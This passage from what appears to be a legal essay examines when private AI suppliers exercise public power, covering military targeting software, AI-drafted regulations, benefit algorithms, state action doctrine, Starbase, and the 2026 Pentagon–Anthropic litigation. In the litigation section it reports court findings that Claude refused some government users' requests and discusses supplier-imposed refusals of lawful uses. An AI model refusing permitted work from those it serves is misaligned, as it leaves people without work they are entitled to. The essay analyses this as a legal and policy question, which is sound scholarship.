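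If the agency writes an AI model's instructions and decides which version runs, the model could be more obedient than any agent a government has used, and Volokh would have no reason to prefer a clerk. Dorfman and Harel could answer that obedience is not participation in public deliberation. Cordelli's point seems stronger. She worries most about cases that the instructions don't settle, and in those cases a model falls back on habits its developer trained into it, so the decision reflects a private company's judgment.

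### A recommended target

The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Palantir's Maven Smart System, military software that used Anthropic's Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran.

The FAR's list of reserved functions includes commanding forces, and the 2011 letter adds combat. Recommending a target counts as neither if an officer makes the choice. A 2023 Defense Department directive also requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The legality of the arrangement therefore depends almost entirely on the officer's approval.

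If she has a ten-hour shift and 300 proposed targets, she has two minutes for each. She can compare the coordinates with a photograph, but she cannot repeat the analysis that put the building on the list, and she may not know which intelligence reports the model relied on. OFPP described this situation, in which an official still gives formal approval but time pressure removes the power to refuse. With thirty targets she would have twenty minutes for each, and use of the same software would be much easier to defend.

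One useful check is how often officers reject a target the model proposes. If they approved all of the last thousand, either the model is extremely good or nobody is really deciding. The military could find out which by slipping known bad targets into the queue during exercises.

No outsider can force a government to keep the choice of military targets with its own officials. People near the target cannot realistically sue, and American judges treat the choice of targets as a political question. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* suggests that some uses, including autonomous military AI, may have to be designed by humans, or by AIs under close human instruction, because lives depend on them. This proposal would cover setting the criteria for targets, which happens before an official signs off on a strike. That seems the better place for the rule, since officials have time to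 think about criteria but may have very little time to think about a particular building.

### A drafted regulation

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. Staff heard in a presentation that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they wanted "good enough" and did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one.

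Under the FAR, services that relate to developing regulations are not normally inherently governmental, though they can become so. The 2011 letter allows contractors to support rule-making "pursuant to specific policy direction". Officials stay within that limit if they decide what a rule on aircraft seats should require and ask Gemini to write it up. The paperwork is the same if they ask Gemini what the rule should require and publish the answer, but then the policy comes from the model, and its draft is close enough to the finished product to preempt their decision.

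The Transportation Department's choice of supplier also raises a possible conflict of interest. The department regulates vehicle safety, and Google has the same parent company, Alphabet, as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Nothing suggests that Gemini favours Waymo, but the letter's conflict-of-interest duty would plainly apply to a consulting firm that offered to draft vehicle rules and had a sister company in the driverless-car business. The department could meet that duty by not using Gemini for rules on automated driving.

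The government has also used AI to decide which rules to remove. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a tool, built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, that was meant to review about 200,000 federal rules and help eliminate half of them. At the housing department it had helped produce decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and one employee said it had sometimes misread the law. Deciding that a rule goes beyond its statute means interpreting the laws of the United States, which the FAIR Act's definition covers. But the ban applies to contractors, and government staff built and ran this tool, so the ban may not have applied even if no official had read the sections.

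Congress wrote the FAIR Act on the assumption that people would do the work, whether they were employed by a company or by the government. The private nondelegation doctrine has the same gap, as the disability claims example showed.

### A visa or a benefit claim

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, as a step towards cancelling their visas. The exclusion for gathering information would cover this use, because the software picked out people and officials made the decisions. But the officials may see only the posts that the software selected, and a sarcastic post can look sincere without the conversation around it.

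Some decisions of this kind have almost no outside check. American courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal of a visa to someone abroad, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024. If a model actually made the decision, the applicant would probably never find out, and the internal ban might be the only remaining limit.

The FAIR Act expressly mentions judgments about entitlements, which should make benefit claims the easier case for the ban. But the discretion test allows a contractor to apply detailed criteria under an agency's supervision, and Medicare could defend the private reviewers' refusals in the WISeR trial on that ground. A patient refused a nerve stimulator could answer that deciding whether her pain is bad enough takes a judgment about her that no criterion fully settles.

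In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), Yiyang Mei and Michael Broyde of Emory University describe automated decisions on welfare and legal status as "acts of rule" and would put the systems that make them under constitutional rules, whoever runs them. They argue that representative institutions must authorise these systems, that local bodies should be able to refuse them, and that individuals should have a right to resist them in matters of conscience. The first demand is modest, and much of administrative law already points towards it. An individual right to refuse is harder to apply to a benefits system, because a claimant who refuses the software still needs someone to decide her claim. In practice, the right would have to mean that an official decides the claim within a reasonable time.

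Finland's 2023 law sets a test that claimants could use, because documents can show whether a person wrote the rules that the software followed. An American claimant would have to prove that an official's approval was a formality. However, the Finnish test excludes learned models even where they would do better than people, and some research cited in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* suggests that algorithms can improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. One compromise would let a model approve claims on its own but require an official to decide every refusal and explain it in her own words. Wrong approvals would cost public money, but auditors could find them later by sampling the files. A person wrongly refused may have no income until somebody reviews the case.

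## When constitutional duties bind a private company

If a private company already holds public power, a court can let it keep that power but hold it to the state's duties, such as hearing people before taking something from them. In the United States, judges do this through the doctrine of state action. The rights in the US Constitution, apart from the ban on slavery, protect people only against government, so a claimant has to show that the company's conduct counts as the government's own. She usually sues under section 1983, a federal statute of 1871 that covers violations of constitutional rights by anyone acting with state authority.

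### Three tests

Courts generally apply three tests to decide whether constitutional duties bind a private company, and meeting any one of them is enough. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) sets out the tests and then applies them to AI.

Under the public function test, a private body is a state actor if it does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a North Carolina prisoner sued a private doctor the state paid to treat inmates. The Supreme Court held that the doctor was a state actor because the state had imprisoned the prisoner and so owed him medical care, and he could not go to anyone else for it.

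Under the compulsion test, a private decision counts as state action if the government forced it or pushed hard for it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), New York nursing homes decided to move patients to cheaper care. The state paid for the patients' care and had designed the form doctors used to assess them, but the Supreme Court found no state action because the doctors made the decisions.

The joint participation test is met when the government is so involved in a private body's work that the two are hard to separate. In 2001 the Supreme Court found this was true of a Tennessee association that regulated school sports, since most of its members were public schools and their officials ran it. A company can also count as governmental if the government created and controls it, as with Amtrak.

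Public money does not satisfy any of these tests by itself. In 1982 the Court held that the Constitution did not restrict a private school's dismissal of teachers, even though the school got nearly all its income from the state. *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023), a note by the law firm Bradley, describes a more recent case. The jam maker Smucker's, a federal supplier since the Second World War, required its staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19 after a presidential order to contractors. Employees with religious objections sued, and a federal appeals court unanimously held that a federal contract had not made the company a state actor.

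### A town that belonged to a shipyard

In the 1940s the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, including its houses, streets, sewers and shops. It also paid the deputy sheriff who policed the town. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on the pavement without the company's permission and refused to leave. The deputy arrested her, and Alabama convicted her of trespass.

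In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the trespassing conviction of Grace Marsh, who had refused to stop handing out religious literature in Chickasaw, a company-owned town. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that Chickasaw was like any other American town except for its owner, and that its residents needed free access to information as much as other citizens did. He added that the more an owner opens his property to the public, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his own.

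Black's remark could have extended *Marsh* to almost any business that invites the public in. The Court extended it to a shopping centre in 1968, when it protected union pickets there, but had abandoned that extension by 1976. The rule now applies only to companies that run whole towns.

In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require a private electricity company in Pennsylvania to give Catherine Jackson a hearing before cutting off her supply for non-payment. Jackson argued that the company owed her a hearing because it was a licensed utility with a local monopoly. The Court rejected this because supplying electricity was not a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". State regulators had approved the company's terms, which included the right to disconnect customers, but they had not ordered it to disconnect anyone.

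In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court applied the same strict test to speech. New York City chose a private non-profit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system, which state law opened to everyone. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held, five to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor, because private companies had often run such channels. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city took on a constitutional duty when it opened the channels, and that the non-profit accepted that duty when it took the job. Her approach fits *West* better. It would also have been easier to apply, because it depends on what the government owed people rather than on whether private companies had historically done the same work.

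In 2020 a federal appeals court relied on *Halleck* to reject a conservative media group's claim that YouTube had to respect the First Amendment because it hosted so much public debate. A person whose question a chatbot refuses to answer would lose for the same reason, even if she had few alternatives. She would have a better case if an official had pressed the developer to block the topic. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with it, but that claim was against the official, not the insurers.

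The strict test also frees some private regulators from constitutional limits. In 2002 a federal appeals court let FINRA's predecessor demand interviews with stockbrokers who were under criminal investigation and wanted to stay silent. The court regarded the regulator as private, so the privilege against self-incrimination did not apply. Racehorse trainers might have a stronger constitutional claim against the horseracing authority, since the Fifth Circuit has described the authority's searches and fines as executive power.

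### What a winning claimant obtains

Marsh's victory overturned her conviction but imposed no penalty on the shipyard. A successful claim under Section 1983 can bring damages, a court order to stop the conduct, and usually the claimant's legal fees. Police officers and other officials can avoid damages if the law was not clear at the time, but in 1997 the Supreme Court refused that protection to guards at a privately run prison.

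Most appeals courts hold a company liable only for its policies or customs, not for one employee's lapse. This is a serious obstacle for a prisoner beaten by a single guard. It should matter much less to someone harmed by software, because a rule written into a program applies to everybody and is easy to describe as a policy.

A claimant who proves only that she had no fair hearing may receive very little. In 1978 the Court held that students suspended without a hearing could recover only one dollar if their suspensions were justified.

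Section 1983 doesn't cover people who act under federal authority. Judges have allowed some damages claims against federal officers without a statute, but in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to extend them to companies. John Malesko, a federal prisoner with a heart condition, said that a guard at his privately run halfway house had made him take the stairs and that he had a heart attack on the way up. If the private firms that review Medicare treatments in the WISeR trial counted as state actors, a patient could at most seek a court order against them. If Texas had hired the same firms for a state programme, she could have claimed damages under Section 1983.

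### Starbase

The closest modern counterpart to Chickasaw is Starbase, at the southern tip of Texas, beside the site where SpaceX launches its largest rockets. The community voted to become a city in 2025. *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government* (Koithan, 2026) reports that it has about 500 residents, mostly SpaceX employees. SpaceX also develops AI, having taken over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and it signed that year's White House accord.

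Three elected commissioners govern the city. Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*, reports that the mayor, Bobby Peden, is SpaceX's vice-president for testing and launches in Texas, and that Commissioner Jordan Buss directs the company's environmental, health and safety work. The third, Lois Wallace, runs clinical trials for a pharmaceutical company.

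By February 2026 Starbase had a volunteer fire department and was planning a police force. Its administrator then proposed a municipal court, with the mayor sitting as judge until the city appointed one (O'Kane 2026, *SpaceX's Starbase city is getting its own court*). In September the city was still looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor.

Starbase is a city government, so the Constitution binds it directly, and *Marsh* adds almost nothing on its public streets. Someone arrested there for handing out leaflets would not have to prove state action. The rule against biased judges also applies. If the mayor tried a person for trespassing on SpaceX's land, the defendant could object that the judge worked for SpaceX, the alleged victim.

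The case could still matter on property that SpaceX owns, but incorporation has probably made it harder to use there. Gulf Shipbuilding was a state actor because it did everything a town government does. SpaceX can now answer that the city does those things and that the company is only a landowner and an employer. If SpaceX evicted a tenant for putting up a union poster, the city would not have acted, and the company would have a good argument that it was not a state actor.

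The longest dispute is over Boca Chica Beach, next to the launch site. In 2009 Texas voters added an "unrestricted" right to use public beaches to the state constitution. Four years later the legislature let Cameron County close Boca Chica for launches, because the federal regulator would not approve the site unless SpaceX could keep people away. In 2025 a last-minute addition to a bill on the state's space commission gave Starbase the power to close the beach (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The South Texas Environmental Justice Network (2026) argued in a court brief that more decision-makers would mean more closures.

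Two environmental groups and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation challenged the closures in a suit that began in 2021, before the city existed. In *Texas General Land Office v. SaveRGV* (2026), the Supreme Court of Texas dismissed the suit without deciding whether the closures are constitutional. The beach amendment "does not create a private right of enforcement", so only public officials can enforce it. Those officials include the attorney general, who intervened to defend the closures, and the county attorney, whose county had ordered them. The tribe may still sue under other law over interference with its religious practices.

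SpaceX is also asking Starbase not to tax its planned gas-fired power plant and AI supercomputer for ten years. The company expects to spend $24 billion on the first phase. It had earlier persuaded Brownsville, the nearest large city, to remove the land from its limits (Ardary, 2026, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed*). In November 2026 the county commissioners voted three to two not to take up a similar request (Edwards, 2026, *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*). Starbase's commission is due to vote on 9 December (Giella, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*).

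Constitutional law offers little help when one company employs most of a city's commission. The rule against biased judges does not cover a vote on taxes, and *Marsh* is about what a company does to outsiders. Texas law normally requires a city official with a substantial interest in a business to declare it and stay out of decisions on that business. But officials who file the declaration may vote anyway if most of the governing body has to file one. Two commissioners out of three are a majority, so the exception would appear to let both vote. The duty to stay out of decisions, which works in an ordinary city because a conflicted member can leave the decision to colleagues, therefore lapses in a city like this.

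In practice, Starbase can give up only its own tax. The county's refusal stands, and the legislature gave the city its power over the beach and can take that power back.

### The vendor behind the decision

Few AI companies own a town, but many sell software that governments use to make decisions about people. Crawford and Schultz argue that companies that sell such systems should often count as state actors. Unlike a word processor, a system that decides who gets a benefit supplies the reasoning that causes the constitutional harm. Its maker therefore resembles the prison doctor in *West*, who used his own judgment, more than the firm that sold the prison its scalpels.

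One example is Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. A nurse had assessed her as needing 56 hours of home care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor entered similar answers into a laptop, and an algorithm cut her hours to 32. Nobody could tell her why. Patients sued the state and stopped the programme, but the state agency had little idea how the software worked and could not correct it, and the companies that could were not part of the lawsuit.

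Crawford and Schultz think the case for suing vendors is strongest when the state cannot remedy the harm, when no other law applies to the vendor, or when the vendor's trade secrets hide what went wrong. A vendor that is a party to a lawsuit has to answer questions about its product.

In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. It gave claimants ten days to answer an online questionnaire and treated a failure to respond as fraud, though many never saw the questionnaire. The system made over 22,000 findings of fraud, 93 per cent of them wrong, and the state then demanded repayment with heavy penalties and took money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants who sued the software companies lost their claims under Michigan's product liability and negligence law, leaving only their constitutional claims.

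*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* seems to be the closest any court has come to the essay's position. In 2018, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the constitutional claims against three vendors, a ruling the essay relies on. In 2022, after the parties had exchanged evidence, the same judge held that two of the vendors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, were state actors. Their employees worked in the agency's office alongside its staff, used state email addresses and reported informally to a state manager. FAST had agreed to configure the system, train the agency's staff and write templates for the notices.

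This order supports the essay less than it first appears to. The judge wrote that the public function test played no role, because the appeals court above him had confined it to things like elections, compulsory purchase of land and company towns. Yet he began his analysis of each vendor by saying that running unemployment benefits is traditionally a state power. The most important factor was how closely the vendors' staff worked with the state's. A company that sold Michigan the same faulty program from another state and never sent anyone there might have escaped the constitutional claims. The order also only let the claims continue, without finding the companies liable.

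Vendors also object, based on *Blum*, that if an official makes the decision, the vendor has only supplied the form. The essay concedes some of this for criminal sentencing, where the judge keeps her discretion. Another objection relies on a 1999 case in which Pennsylvania let insurers stop paying for injured workers' treatment while private reviewers checked whether it was necessary. The Supreme Court held that the insurers were not state actors. But those insurers were withholding their own money, while a benefits vendor helps decide who receives the state's money.

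The vendors can also argue that claimants don't need to sue them, because the Constitution binds the agency anyway. The 2017 Houston teachers' case is good evidence for this. The school district rated teachers with a score that a private company, SAS Institute, calculated from pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, and nobody at the district could explain or check a score. During the lawsuit, SAS let one expert look at the system, at its own office and on its own laptop, with only pen and paper for notes.

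The teachers' union sued only the district. The judge held that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and that this could violate their right to due process. He didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if a secret method prevented a fair procedure, the district should stop using it. The district settled and stopped using the method.

That remedy is strong, and seeking it is much simpler than proving that a vendor is a state actor, so a claimant should probably start there. But the teachers still did not learn whether their scores were right, and SAS remained free to sell the same score to other districts.

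The essay does not help much against frontier developers because a footnote excludes general-purpose software, including general-purpose AI. The exclusion mattered little in 2019, when governments mostly bought systems built for one job. An agency can now give a general model a page of instructions and have it assess disability claims. In cases the instructions do not cover, the model's judgment comes from the developer's training, and the essay says that supplying this judgment should make a vendor responsible. The exclusion would exempt that developer but cover a small firm that had packaged the same model for benefits offices. A better test would be who chose how the model handles the cases that the agency's instructions do not cover. Under the reasoning in *Cahoo*, a developer that sent engineers to an agency to configure the model would be at much greater risk than one that only sold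 access.

### Britain looks at the power itself

British courts faced a similar problem with a body that had no legal powers. The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, a private association in the City of London, wrote and enforced the rules for company takeovers. Anyone who defied it could lose access to the markets. In *Datafin* (1987), a bidder complained that the panel had wrongly cleared its rivals of breaking the rules. The panel replied that courts review only powers that come from statute or the Crown.

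The Court of Appeal held that it could review the panel. It reasoned that judges should consider the nature of a body's power as well as its source, and that the government had deliberately relied on the panel instead of legislating. Datafin still lost, because the panel had done nothing unlawful. The judges also said they would normally let the panel's decisions stand and correct its reasoning for future cases, to avoid disrupting live takeovers.

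English courts may decline to review a private body's decisions when its power comes from agreement, which matters for any company whose customers accept its terms. The Aga Khan's filly Aliysa finished first in the Oaks in 1989, but the Jockey Club, which then ran British racing, disqualified her in November 1990 over a drug test. The Court of Appeal refused to review the decision in 1992 because the Aga Khan had agreed to the club's rules, even though an owner who refused them could not race in Britain.

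If British ministers adopted the safety rules of a committee of AI developers instead of legislating, the committee would be much like the Takeover Panel. A single developer deciding what its own model may do would be more like the Jockey Club, and its users would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 also binds private bodies when they carry out "functions of a public nature". In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a private care home wanted to remove an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease after a dispute with her family. The council had placed her there and paid most of the fees. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the company was not performing a public function, so she could not rely on her right to respect for her home against it. The majority treated the company as an ordinary business with a contract. In 2008, Parliament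 reversed the result for publicly arranged care with a short clause stating that such homes perform a public function. Legislators could do the same for companies whose software decides benefit claims, so that courts would not have to decide whether the software was a tool.

### When a company's acts are the state's

International law also treats some private conduct as a state's own, and one of its leading cases concerns a chartered company. In 1906 an American general visited Palmas, a small island south of the Philippines that the United States thought it had acquired from Spain, and found a Dutch flag flying. The United States and the Netherlands went to arbitration, where the Dutch relied largely on agreements that the Dutch East India Company had made with local rulers since 1677.

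The arbitrator, Max Huber, ruled in 1928 that the island belonged to the Netherlands. The company, dissolved more than a century earlier, had held powers from the Dutch state to make treaties and govern territory, so he treated its acts in international law as the state's own.

Under the modern rule, Article 5 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private body's conduct counts as the state's if domestic law empowered the body to exercise governmental authority and it was acting in that capacity. The standard example is a private prison guard. The state remains responsible even if the guard exceeds his instructions. Cities are already organs of the state, so what Starbase's commissioners do counts as conduct of the United States under international law without this rule.

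The rule binds the state, not the company. An injured foreigner generally depends on her own government to bring the claim, and it may choose not to. By contrast, a claimant who proves state action under section 1983 can collect from the company itself.

Article 5 also requires that a law confer the power. It would cover a company that a statute authorised to decide asylum claims with its model, but not a developer that released a dangerous model on its own initiative. A state harmed by the release would have to argue that the developer's government failed to prevent the harm. A tribunal accepted a claim of that kind in 1941, holding Canada responsible for fumes that a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had sent over farms in Washington state.

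## When the government depends on its supplier

The tests for state action examine what a government gave a company or did together with it. They do not account for the power a company gains by selling the government something that is hard to replace.

A tax office that can overrule its software supplier and cancel the contract at a month's notice would pass the subordination test, even if moving to another system took two years. The supplier could use that dependence to put pressure on the office, which economists call hold-up. The pressure is stronger when the next-best product is worse, switching takes longer and people would suffer more in the meantime. Courts do not measure these factors when they decide whether a delegation is lawful.

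In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the power a supplier has when the government depends on it. The Pentagon said it had many other suppliers, but it gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got similar agreements at about the same time.

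Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. Anthropic let them use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets on its own, and that surveillance law was written before software could watch everyone at once. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any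 lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei published a statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

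About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. He threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help with the change. Hegseth then accused Anthropic in a post of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The ban would have reached far beyond defence, since eight of the ten largest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*.

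### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it therefore had to sue in two places.

The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own contracts and from its contractors' work on them. By February 2026 the government had issued one order under the 2018 Act, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

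The case under the older statute went to Judge Rita Lin in California. She blocked the designation and the wider bans in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. The government stopped defending this concern after Anthropic explained that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model after delivery, which nobody contradicted. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

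The government's remaining justification was a lack of trust, which Michael had based largely on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had punished the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also pointed to conduct that made little sense if officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just proposed treating the company as essential to national defence, and the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

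The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

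In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would do what it needed. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, he reasoned, Claude had refused government users more than once, and a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation overseas. He also held that the company had received a fair chance to respond, and that it lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because it favoured AI regulation.

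Lin had considered some of the same events and given them little weight. The refusals in her record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another company about the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

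Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reprints part of her opinion. The majority took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something, as one manipulates a doorknob. She thought it meant deliberate, deceptive tampering, because the word ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code. Her reading seems better, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat almost any of these developers as a supply-chain risk.

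Katsas identified a problem that Lin's ruling does not solve. At the hearing in May, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said that AI three months later "will be totally different from the AI of today". Anthropic cannot change the copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon can test the new model too, though tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances. A customer that needs the newest model therefore depends on its supplier again every few months.

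As of early December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 Act, but Lin's ruling against the older designation and the wider bans still stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Anthropic and the administration have kept dealing with each other, and the company signed the White House accord on AI safety four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit.

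### A private veto, or a seller's terms?

Hegseth's argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the country uses force.
2. Congress and the courts have already limited those decisions, so officials may choose any use that is lawful.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes away a choice that the law left to officials.
4. If the military depends on the product, it cannot recover that choice by going elsewhere.

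On this view, the supplier has a veto over an elected government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical argument that a military relying on an AI system for a mission needs to know in advance that the supplier will not dispute a lawful use. Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with much of this, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly.

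Anthropic's argument also has four steps:

1. No company has to sell to the military.
2. A company that may refuse to sell at all may sell for some purposes and not others.
3. A buyer that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.
4. The terms therefore bind the government only as long as it accepts them.

The arguments conflict over whether the government can replace the supplier, which is a question of fact. In February 2026 the facts mostly favoured Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. But replacement took time. The grace period was six months, and Claude was part of the software that ranked targets for the strikes on Iran.

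An agency may lawfully buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans, but for decades a shortage of people to read it limited how much the agency could use. AI removes that limit without any change in the law, so "lawful" now covers much more than legislators had in mind. This weakens Hegseth's second premise.

Anthropic's second premise is open to an objection about timing. A refusal at the start does a buyer little harm, but a new condition can do a lot of harm once the buyer has built its systems around a product. That objection does not fit this case well, because the two restrictions were there from the beginning and the Pentagon wanted to change them. Michael made the more serious allegation that Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for any exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations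 beyond its usage policy. If it had, the government would have had a stronger case, because commanders can plan around a fixed rule, while case-by-case permission involves the company in each decision.

Neither restriction was an exercise of public power as defined here, because Anthropic's terms bound only a customer that had agreed to them. Americans could not have enforced the surveillance clause meant to protect them, and it protected them only until the Pentagon changed supplier.

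Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules. He points out that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get its AI from another company, so only legislation can limit surveillance regardless of who supplies the model. He also asks readers to imagine a different president in 2029 who wants to stop using xAI's models because the company won't support asylum processing. People who cheered Anthropic would probably want that president to be free to do so. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what developers must or must not build into them, and what the public may learn about their use.

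Congress has the authority to set limits because it funds the military, and in 1973 it ended American combat in Indochina by cutting off the money. The bigger problem is whether it is willing to act. Rozenshtein called for urgent action in February, and the parties were still relying on a 2018 procurement law when the D.C. Circuit ruled in September. Until Congress acts, the only limits beyond older law are those a company writes. These are better than nothing, but a chief executive can drop them for a large enough contract.

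### Other suppliers and better contracts

The simplest remedy for dependence is another supplier, and the government needs no special power to switch. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. The main legal limit concerns motive. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish haulier's contract merely because he had criticised its officials. The government may weigh a contractor's criticism against its own needs as a customer, but that allowance does not cover a campaign to stop other companies from dealing with the critic.

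The practical limits on changing suppliers are harder to overcome than the legal ones. To replace a model, the Pentagon has to test the new one, clear it for classified networks and rebuild the software around it. Buyers can reduce the delay by keeping two suppliers ready from the start. The US Air Force did this in 1984, when it began splitting its orders for fighter engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric after years of trouble with a single supplier. An agency could keep two models tested for every important job. This would cost more, and it would not help if both developers refused the same use.

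An agency can guard against dependence on a supplier when it writes the contract. Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the company could withhold the next version but not the one in use. An agency could require the same arrangement in every AI contract, along with notice of changes, a right to test new versions and help moving its data. A standard federal clause for vital services has long required contractors to keep working for up to 90 days after a contract ends while a successor takes over. A benefits system that took a year to replace would need a much longer period.

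Contracts can also work as regulation, because the government buys so much that a clause in all its contracts can change how a whole industry behaves, without a statute or public comment. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo was a rule of this kind. Courts limit such rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they believed outside the funded work. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic similarly reached outside the government's contracts, and no statute authorised it.

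### Compulsory orders

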